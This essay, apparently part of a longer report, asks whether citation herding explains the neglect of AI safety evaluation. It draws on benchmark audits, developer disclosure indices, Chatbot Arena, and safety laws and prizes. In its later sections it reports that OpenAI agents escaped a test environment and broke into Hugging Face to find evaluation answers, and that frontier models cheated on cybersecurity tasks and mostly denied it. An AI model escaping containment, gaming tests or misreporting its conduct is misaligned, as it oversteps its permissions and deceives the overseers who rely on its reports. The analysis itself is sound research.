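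This pattern fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. But the statistical tests use only scores, so they can't show why researchers chose what to measure. Researchers may have chosen simple benchmarks because these are easier to publish, because they cost less, or because nobody knows how to build better ones. The correlations also don't show that these researchers would otherwise have measured more difficult harms.

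Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report how closely their scores track capability, as do Li and colleagues. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so a creator could fairly easily run a new benchmark on some of the same models and make the comparison. Reporting the correlation would help readers recognize a capability test that is labeled as a safety benchmark. A low correlation would be less useful as a target, because a benchmark can have one without measuring any important harm.

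## Developers' reports and interviews with evaluators

Most of the evidence so far concerns published benchmarks and papers. But much of the testing of AI models happens inside the companies that build them, and the results may never appear in a paper. Audits of company reports and interviews with evaluators give a partial view of this work. They cover both first-party evaluation (testing by a model's developer) and third-party evaluation (testing by anyone else).

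### Capability results and safety results

Leading developers report far more results on well-known capability benchmarks than on well-known safety benchmarks. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's institute HAI, checked which results developers had reported for seven prominent models on nine capability benchmarks and nine that it calls responsible AI benchmarks. The second group includes BBQ (social bias), HarmBench (harmful requests) and WMDP (knowledge useful for weapons).

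| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results, but only 5 of the 63 possible results on responsible AI.

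The choice of benchmarks makes this gap look larger than the actual gap between capability and safety testing. The capability list contains tests that developers already treat as a shared standard, and there are no such tests for safety. A company could run 20 safety tests of its own and still have a zero in the last column. Stanford HAI acknowledges that leading companies test for safety internally, but says they rarely publish results from a common set of tests.

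A zero also doesn't mean that nobody has published the result. HELM Safety, a public set of tests, includes BBQ and HarmBench and covers models from the major developers. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, so the benchmark is nearly saturated. Developers may see little reason to report results on tests where their competitors also score well.

Third parties also pay more attention to capability. According to Stanford HAI, the public platforms that most shape a model's reputation mainly test reasoning, programming, mathematics and image handling. One reason is that some safety tests are hard to apply across settings. A fairness measure designed for a hiring tool may make no sense in a clinic. Resistance to jailbreaks is easier to compare, but developers differ widely in whether and how they report it. Gray Swan's tracker, which compares 20 models on the same test for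 cheating, is a recent exception.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that does not depend on particular benchmarks. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company could disclose about its main model. Twelve companies published an evaluation of the model's capabilities when they released it, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published an evaluation of its risks.

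Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, so at least five of them named risks without publishing test results at release. The indicator counts only results published with the model, so these companies may have skipped the tests, kept the results private, or published them later.

Outsiders can't easily check the results of either capability or risk evaluations. Two companies released the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability evaluations, and only IBM did so for its risk evaluations. A model can score well on a test because it has seen the answers, but no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests.

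Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference in how developers report capability and risk. Good capability results help sell a model, while publishing risks could make customers more likely to sue the company. These incentives would exist even if all benchmarks were equally popular, so the difference in reporting is not in itself evidence of crowding.

### Topics that developers leave out

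A broader audit looked at which harms developers cover. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers had released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by third parties. They scored the reporting on seven topics from 0 to 3:

- 0: no evaluation.
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
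- 2: a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, with little explanation of the method.
- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the result and its context.

The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. The table shows how many of the 186 release reports scored 0 on each topic.

| Topic | Reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of people who label data or moderate content | 92% |
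| Privacy | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
| Financial costs | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

Some of these topics fall outside safety evaluation. The cost of training a model is not in itself a harm, and testing a model can't reveal how the people who labeled its data were treated. The audit also leaves out dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The audit is therefore good evidence that developers say little about several everyday harms, but it can't show whether they neglect safety evaluation as a whole.

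The choice of topics can change which company looks careless. Meta's release reports averaged 1.18 and Anthropic's 0.51, but more than half of that gap comes from environmental costs, on which Meta scored 2.75 and Anthropic 0. In the transparency index, Anthropic satisfied 60% of the indicators on risk and Meta 20%. xAI, the developer of Grok, did poorly in all of these audits. It scored 0 on all seven topics, shared last place in the transparency index, and reported results for none of the 18 benchmarks that Stanford HAI checked.

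Reuel and colleagues found that third parties gave much more detail than developers, with an average score of 2.64 compared with 0.77. The comparison is not quite fair to developers, because they got a 0 for every topic that a release report left out, while third-party studies were scored only on the topics they examined. Judging by the published figures, release reports scored about 1.7 on the topics they did cover, which makes the gap about half as large.

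Third parties also concentrate on certain topics. The audit's data include 2,719 third-party results, each for one model and one topic. Just over half concern sensitive content, while privacy and environmental impact account for about 6% each. None concern working conditions. Third parties also tend to test prominent models, mostly from the United States and China, and overlook less popular ones.

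This looks like crowding within safety evaluation, but access explains part of it. Outsiders can easily test a model for hateful content, as they can for jailbreaks, but they can't estimate its carbon emissions without information that only the developer or its data center has. The counts also exaggerate the effort spent on sensitive content, because one leaderboard that tests 50 models adds 50 results.

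### Whether disclosure is getting worse

Developers now disclose less about some harms than they used to. Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores imply that the average score for environmental costs fell from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. The average for bias fell from about 0.9 to 0.6.

Part of the decline could reflect a change in who was releasing models, since the data include 17 models from 2022 and 47 from 2025. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early language models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent one. Reports by Google and Anthropic followed a similar pattern.

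The decline has not been steady. The average for bias was 0.3 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.1 in the third, its highest in more than two years. Only 11 models came out that quarter, so a few detailed reports could account for the rise.

The transparency index fell more sharply, from an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, after rising from 37 in 2023. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, though Stanford HAI presents the drop as a loss of transparency. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, revised 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. They also made some criteria stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

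All 14 developers in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) submitted reports about themselves, often including previously unpublished information. In the 2025 index, only 7 of the 13 companies did so, and Wan and colleagues searched public sources for information on the other 6. The 2025 index leaves out another 10 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part or did not reply.

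Some of the fall in scores reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Six companies that were in both editions also scored lower, by 2 points (Amazon) to 37 points (Mistral), so new companies can't explain the whole drop. The stricter criteria may explain much of the rest.

Even a real fall in the index would be weak evidence about safety testing. Only nine of the 100 indicators concern the evaluation of capabilities and risks, and many of the others cover topics such as training data, energy use and the number of users, so the average could drop by 18 points without any change in how companies test for harm.

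In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), companies satisfied an average of 62% of the indicators on capabilities and 24% of those on risks. In 2025 the averages were 40% and 32%. The gap shrank from 38 points to 8, mainly because the capability score fell. The indicators also changed, so the smaller gap is not good evidence that companies have become more open about risks.

### Reasons to report or stay silent

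Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and nonprofit developers in September 2025 to find out why reports have gaps. Some answers suggest that companies do not run certain tests. One person at a commercial developer said evaluations often take place only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Others described a shortage of staff or a lack of good methods, particularly for privacy and working conditions.

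Other answers suggest that companies know more than they publish. The same person said that companies give bias reasonable consideration but play it down in the current political climate. Another said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies report nothing about it, to avoid looking bad. Developers used to publish detailed emissions figures, so the lack of a method can't be the main reason they stopped.

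Sensitive content gets more attention because it threatens a company's reputation. Businesses worry that a model will produce something offensive in front of customers, while biased decisions are less visible. One interviewee added that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than most other social impacts. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, although the reward here is avoiding embarrassment rather than earning citations.

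The interviewees' main reasons were sales, regulation, reputation, staffing and the difficulty of measurement. The popularity of capability benchmarks was not among them. This is only weak evidence against crowding, because the interviews were about obstacles to reporting on social impacts. Employees may also not know why managers gave another team more people or computing power. The interviewees were ten volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, so their answers can identify reasons but can't show how common they are.

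### Who uses safety benchmarks

People who build safety benchmarks often do not know whether anyone uses them. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one in academia, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". Two had adapted or tried out their benchmarks with clients, but were still unsure whether anyone else had adopted them.

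Participants in industry did not use published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. They relied instead on red-teaming, product usage records and user feedback, because the results had to inform real decisions. One participant said it was unclear what should follow from a good or bad score on a safety benchmark, and suspected that companies often publish such benchmarks for public relations. Another worried that these benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety, but also thought they could help hold companies accountable.

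The interviews also suggest why good safety benchmarks take so much work to build. The participant who worked on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. To reach enough agreement, the team held training sessions and group discussions, followed by several rounds of labeling. A mathematics benchmark may contain errors, but its creators rarely have to negotiate what counts as a correct answer. The extra work could deter researchers from building safety benchmarks even if these earned as many citations as other benchmarks.

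Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found similar doubts about benchmarks in general in *More than Marketing?*. They interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against them, including academics, policy analysts and product developers. Most were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models. But while a low score could stop a company from deploying a model, a high score did not guarantee deployment.

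Academics generally considered public benchmarks a suitable measure of research progress, while people in product development and policy often found them inadequate for important decisions. The main complaint was that the tests differed too much from how people would use the model. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools at a US hospital, none of which performed as well as their measured accuracy had led people to expect. Some practitioners responded by building internal benchmarks closer to their own needs, though even these were often not enough for a decision.

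Hardy and colleagues report that the mere existence of a benchmark can make a research subfield grow, which supports the idea that benchmarks attract crowds. If they are right, academics may be drawn to capability evaluation because it already has benchmarks. The effect is probably weaker in companies, because evaluators there choose tests that help them decide what to release. Crowding around public benchmarks could therefore shape academic research on safety without having much effect on developers' safety testing.

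Both studies recruited participants through professional networks and social media, so people with strong opinions about benchmarks may have been more likely to volunteer. Hardy and colleagues interviewed people in September 2024, before AI agents became widespread, and asked about benchmarks of all kinds. The five interviews by Li and colleagues are more recent and deal specifically with safety, but they show only that some companies work this way. Neither study asked a representative sample of evaluators how they divide their time between capability and safety.

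### Tests that companies keep private

If many companies rely on internal tests, public reports are a poor guide to how much testing takes place. Suppose, for illustration, that an audit looks for tests of ten hazards at each of ten companies, and finds published results for 20 of the 100 combinations. Either of these situations could produce that finding:

| | Heavy private testing | Little testing |
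|---|---|---|
| Tested, result published | 20 | 20 |
| Tested, result kept private | 70 | 5 |
| Not tested | 10 | 75 |

If the hazards are equally important, neglect is far more likely in the second situation, but the audit can't distinguish between the two.

Audits can also miss public results, so some of what looks unreported is in documents the auditors didn't find. When Wan and colleagues showed companies their draft scores, the companies corrected, clarified or added information on an average of 19 indicators, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, an AI agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight.

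There is good evidence that leading companies do some serious safety testing before release. Bengio and colleagues report that several of them added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies also published or updated plans that year for managing the risks of more capable models. These plans are weaker evidence because they don't show that the companies carried out any tests. Most of the commitments are voluntary, although a few governments have begun to make some of them legally binding.

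If companies do extensive safety testing in private, that would weaken the prediction that crowding leads to neglect, because the work is being done even though it is not published. Their evaluators would also be working without expecting citations, which would suggest that the rewards of academic publishing have little influence on them. The shortage of published safety results would then be due to secrecy, and changing how universities count citations would do little to fix it.

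If a company tests its models privately, outsiders cannot verify that the tests are valid and cover the most important hazards. They also cannot tell whether the published results are representative or only the favorable ones. If companies withhold bad results more often than good ones, the public record will make models look safer than they are. Secrecy also wastes effort, because each company has to develop its own tests and cannot learn from the others' mistakes. Regulators and customers might therefore have too little information for their decisions even when a company has tested enough for its own.

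Third-party testing fills only some of this gap, partly because published studies tend to lag behind the technology. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning. They could measure the lag for 12,668 of these papers, using Epoch AI's capability index. In the median paper, the model was 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

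Few papers included test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of them. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The study also covers tests of ability, not safety, and does not establish why researchers used older models. Cost and limited access are plausible reasons. If safety researchers face the same limits, they will often publish results on models that leading companies have already replaced.

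An auditor could learn more by inspecting companies' internal test records in confidence. To protect sensitive results, the auditor could publish only the number of tests on each hazard and the staff and computing power each company used for them. Records from several years would also show whether a company moved people from safety to capability testing when a new capability benchmark became popular, which no public audit can detect.

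## How the rewards for benchmarks differ from the rewards for citations

The creators of a benchmark may earn citations from researchers who use it, while the developers of the tested systems may win customers with a high score. The theory of citation herding fits the creators fairly well but the developers badly, because a company that moved people from safety testing to a popular capability benchmark would probably not be doing it for citations.

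| | Citations | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the reward | Other researchers | Researchers, customers, investors and governments |
| What popularity leads to | More citations | More users, until saturation |
| How to do better | Write a better paper or choose a busier topic | Build a better system or train it for the test |
| Commercial value | Usually small | Can be large |
| Effect of secrecy | Nobody can cite the work | The answers stay out of training data |
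| Who controls access to the subject | Often nobody with a stake in the result | Often the company under test |

### Rewards from customers

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models that began in 2023, shows how much a capability score can matter to a developer. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe it as the standard way to compare AI models, with great influence over the media, industry and academic research. They studied 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 organizations.

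The Arena converts votes into scores. If one model leads another by D points, its chance of winning a vote between them, ignoring ties, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 10 points means winning about 51%. When the leading models are closely matched, a small error in the scores can change their order.

Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let a few developers test many versions of a model in private and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. This practice raises scores even if every version is equally good. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the best of 27 equal versions will score about 10 points too high on average, and the best of three about 4 points too high. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score and to limit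 private testing, for example to three versions at a time. Scoring the chosen version again with fresh votes would also remove the bias.

Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed this, and they submitted private versions of their own models to measure the advantage of doing so.

A developer can profit from a high benchmark rank even if nobody cites its work. Where customers and investors watch capability scores, developers may therefore have a stronger reason to put capability ahead of safety than one would expect from citation herding alone.

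### Popularity and saturation

A paper can collect citations for decades, but a fixed benchmark stops being useful once the best systems all score near the top. This saturation should break up crowds around capability benchmarks, but researchers who left one popular benchmark have often gone to another, as when attention moved from image recognition to tests of language models.

The Arena does not saturate in this way, because it compares models with one another and visitors keep asking new questions. Its popularity can also build on itself, because a developer whose models appear in many contests collects many requests and votes, which it can use to improve its next model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data, Google received 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

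Safety evaluations saturate too. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether the two models could break into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to the report, the network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. Both models solved it, although it was the hardest such network the institute had built. The institute will need a harder test to find out what later models can do.

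Saturation may make neglect more likely, because it gives safety evaluators more work and helps them only if some of the people who leave capability benchmarks switch to safety.

### Training for the test

An author can't do much to a finished paper to make people cite it, but a developer can train a model for a particular test. Singh and colleagues measured how much this helps by training models with different shares of Arena data and testing them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same source. A model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, while one trained on a mix with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Some of this gain may be useful to people who ask similar questions, but it is weak evidence of the model's general quality.

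A crowd around a safety benchmark could make models safer in a way that a crowd around a research topic can't. For example, if a developer trains an agent not to delete other people's files in a test, the agent may also stop deleting them in real use. But the model may learn only to pass the test. Yu and colleagues warn that safety benchmarks often use a measure such as the refusal rate as if it were the real outcome, although halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

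A model may also try to score well in ways its developer never intended. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes how a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The report also mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously elsewhere.

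Developers use benchmark scores to guide training, so the choice of a benchmark has larger consequences than the choice of a research topic. They are likely to reduce the hazards that popular tests cover, while other hazards go unmeasured and uncorrected. Neglect of these untested hazards could therefore be worse than citation herding would suggest, even if total safety effort grows.

### Safety as a selling point

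A good safety score can also help sell a model. Gray Swan launched its public tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks, including its test of how often agents cheat. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in that test, and the news coverage was favorable to both companies. For example, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the two companies' newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Gray Swan makes such coverage easy by offering journalists charts and summaries. According to InternetUA, one purpose of the tracker is to help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model.

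Businesses have an interest in this result because a company that lets an agent manage its files will suffer if the agent cheats, so it may pay more for one that doesn't. It has much less to lose if the same model helps a stranger make a chemical weapon. Gray Swan also tests for that, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts and Gemini 4 Neon's in 5.7%. A customer who wants help with spreadsheets has little reason to pay more for the lower failure rate, unless a scandal would also hurt the customer.

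Commercial rewards should therefore reduce the neglect of harms to customers more than the neglect of harms to other people. Citation herding gives no reason to expect this difference, so comparing how neglected the two kinds of harm are would help distinguish the two explanations.

A safety test also gives developers nothing to advertise if every model does badly. In July 2026, the UK institute checked whether five leading models cheated on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. A company might prefer that nobody ran such a test, which is a reason for outsiders to run it and publish all the scores, as Gray Swan promises to do.

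### Tests that have to stay secret

A benchmark's scores mean little if developers train models on its questions, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private. For some hazards, secrecy also helps prevent misuse, since a detailed test of knowledge about biological weapons could help someone make them.

A benchmark earns citations when other researchers use it, and Chu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with working public code had higher citation density. A university researcher who keeps a safety test secret may therefore lose many of those citations, whereas a company can run the test itself and charge for the service. Secrecy thus makes academics more likely to neglect safety tests, but it may matter less to businesses and government institutes.

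Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators, including Chatbot Arena, that hide some or all of their methods. Secrecy can hide mistakes for a long time, and FrontierMath's private problems contained many errors before Epoch AI corrected them. An evaluator could publish a small sample of its questions and let independent experts inspect the rest in confidence.

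### Access to the models

AI developers control much of what an evaluator can do, whereas no company decides who may study a gene. The AI Security Institute ran its Zero Energy test with the models' cybersecurity safeguards switched off. With safeguards on, a model may refuse to attack a network, and a refusal is little evidence of whether the model could do it. Ordinary users cannot switch these safeguards off, and a university team without an agreement with OpenAI could not have repeated the test.

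Cost is another barrier. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes to participants in its competitions to break models' safeguards. In its November 2026 competition, which covered 24 models, the success rate of attempts ranged from 0.3% against the most resistant model to 11.4% against the least resistant. At a rate of 0.3%, a tester needs about 333 attempts for each success. As safeguards improve, outsiders need more attempts to measure how often those safeguards fail.

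Limited access and high costs make neglect of safety evaluation more likely, whatever the citations are worth. Realistic tests of hacking or self-replication are particularly hard to run because they may require special access, security staff and a lot of computing power. Capability evaluation has some of the same problems, but developers have good commercial reasons to help with tests that could make their models look impressive.

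### Prizes for safety benchmarks

A prize can reward a benchmark before anyone has cited it. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks in a competition called SafeBench. It awarded three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. One of the larger prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether agents follow instructions hidden in the material they read. The smaller prizes went to benchmarks on subjects including laboratory biology and models that hide their true aims.

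Judges can choose work on hazards that few people study, so prizes could counteract citation herding. The SafeBench winners are a mixed example because they included a benchmark on jailbreaks, which many researchers already study. A competition may also reward work that people would have done anyway. To find out whether the competition led to any new benchmarks, its organizers would have to compare the entrants with similar researchers who didn't know about the prize.

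The prizes are small for the work involved. A prize of $50,000 would not pay a small team for a year, and the winners would still need money to maintain their benchmark. Entrants also bear the cost of failure. A grant paid in advance would be more helpful to researchers who can't afford to spend months on a test that may not work.

Gray Swan's competitions instead pay people who find new ways to break a model. This can expose unexpected weaknesses, but Gray Swan decides in advance which models and harms to include. Yu and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should give outsiders a way to submit new attacks and receive credit for them. Universities could count this credit alongside citations.

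### Laws and government testing

Governments can create demand for safety evaluation that has nothing to do with citations. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's Code of Practice, from July 2025, offers them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign its chapter on safety agree to assess four kinds of risk:

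- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

They also agree to report their results to the EU's AI Office and to use independent evaluators. There are exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find anyone qualified. The Act, as passed in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

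California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much third parties took part. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

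Under the law, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition excludes bias and bad medical advice. The law lets companies write their own plans and choose their own tests. It requires them to say how much they used outside evaluators, but a company that used none could comply by saying so.

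*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach. Regulators don't yet know which tests work best, so the law lets companies experiment and makes them disclose enough for the government to check their claims. But it concludes that California needs to strengthen the organizations that carry out evaluations. A legal duty to disclose is of limited use if few people can verify what companies disclose.

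AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that the company asked for a stronger law in August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

In September 2026, California enacted two laws on independent audits. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets criteria for recognizing organizations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. These audits examine the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed its procedures without learning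 whether those procedures detect the most important hazards. The laws could create many auditing jobs and still leave a shortage of good safety tests.

An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalized the testing framework on August 3. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers models' hacking abilities. But officials had not disclosed the document, the measures it uses or the date when testing would start,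 according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the document was still secret in September. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much testing it has produced.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published more about its tests. It is a research organization within a government department, not a regulator, so it depends on developers to cooperate. Its results on Zero Energy and on cheating are the clearest evidence that a public body can pay for demanding safety evaluations without relying on academic rewards.

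These measures make the neglect of certain hazards less likely than one would expect from citation herding. They could also create new crowding, because governments have chosen similar priorities. All four arrangements include cyberattacks, and several include weapons and loss of control. If evaluators choose their work according to the available funding, everyday harms may receive less attention than before.

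Companion chatbots are an exception. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from leading companies and universities on users who become addicted to a chatbot or form a relationship with it. In September 2026, California enacted SB 1119, which requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, write that no other US law requires either. Legislators have thus created demand for evaluation in an area where researchers had published very little.

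### Do people with secure jobs cover neglected risks?

Lowery and colleagues found that senior scientists and those in government laboratories work on less crowded genes. If career pressure has the same effect in AI, government institutes and nonprofits should spend more of their effort on neglected hazards than academics do.

Some evidence fits this prediction. The AI Security Institute tests for hacking and cheating by agents, and built RepliBench, a benchmark for self-replication. Few papers at the main machine learning conferences deal with such dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Safety helped create WMDP, the test of knowledge useful for weapons, and MASK, the test of honesty.

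An organization's type does not always predict what it evaluates. Epoch AI is a nonprofit, but its FrontierMath benchmark measures mathematical ability. The US framework concentrates on hacking, which is also a priority for the UK institute and for many companies. Gray Swan, a private company, covers nine areas of risk, including manipulation and loss of control. An organization can therefore cover a wide range of hazards without offering its staff the security of a government job.

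Public bodies may also leave gaps. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned, covered bias, privacy and environmental effects in 2025. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise in the most capable systems, partly to complement other reviews, so the change is not necessarily a sign of neglect. But it shows that a group that doesn't follow the academic crowd can still leave out many harms.

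Even a clear difference between institutions would not prove that career pressure caused it. A government institute has better access to models, and its staff work on what the government considers important. Jobs at nonprofits can be insecure because they often depend on grants from a few donors. Researchers who care most about rare but severe risks may also be more likely to apply to such organizations.

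No study has compared the hazards that these groups cover. A researcher could start by recording who made each of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, but that sample is probably too small. If public bodies and nonprofits had made 10 of the benchmarks, and 4 of those dealt with neglected hazards compared with 6 of the other 30, their rate would be twice as high (40% against 20%). But a lead at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five. A better study would use several hundred evaluations and a ranking of hazards that experts had agreed on beforehand. It could also follow people who moved from universities to government institutes and check whether they changed topics.

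### How far the analogy holds

The best argument for the analogy is that benchmarks and busy research topics both visibly reward people for joining others. A high score on a famous benchmark is worth more than the same score on an obscure one, because more people understand it. This gives developers a reason to compete where their rivals already do, and academics a reason to use the tests that developers report. The attention on Chatbot Arena also brought data that helped the leading companies stay ahead. If money strengthens the attraction that citations already create, studies of science may underestimate the crowding in AI.

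This argument is strongest within academic safety research. A researcher who builds another benchmark for a familiar hazard can count on an audience and a standard way to report results. Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for known problems. Convenience may explain much of this, but citation herding would also favor known problems.

The best argument against the analogy is that safety evaluation could remain neglected even if citation herding disappeared. If every university stopped counting citations, developers would still want scores that sell their models, most outsiders would still be unable to switch off a model's safeguards, and companies would still hesitate to publish bad results. None of these obstacles depends on how many researchers work on a topic. Safety papers also receive more citations on average than other AI papers, so an academic who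 cared only about citations would not obviously avoid safety.

The argument against the analogy is much stronger for testing inside companies, because managers decide who works on what, and sales, laws and fear of scandal affect those decisions more directly than citations do. Citation herding remains a plausible reason why some hazards get less attention than others in academic work, though the evidence for it is limited.

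Gray Swan's tracker could help test how much a popular safety benchmark affects what developers publish. Before its launch, few developers had to worry about a public ranking for cheating. If they publish more about cheating over the next year, but no more about hazards that the tracker leaves out, that would suggest that visible comparisons direct their attention. If they publish less about those other hazards, that would be more worrying, because it would suggest that one popular safety test had drawn effort away from the rest.
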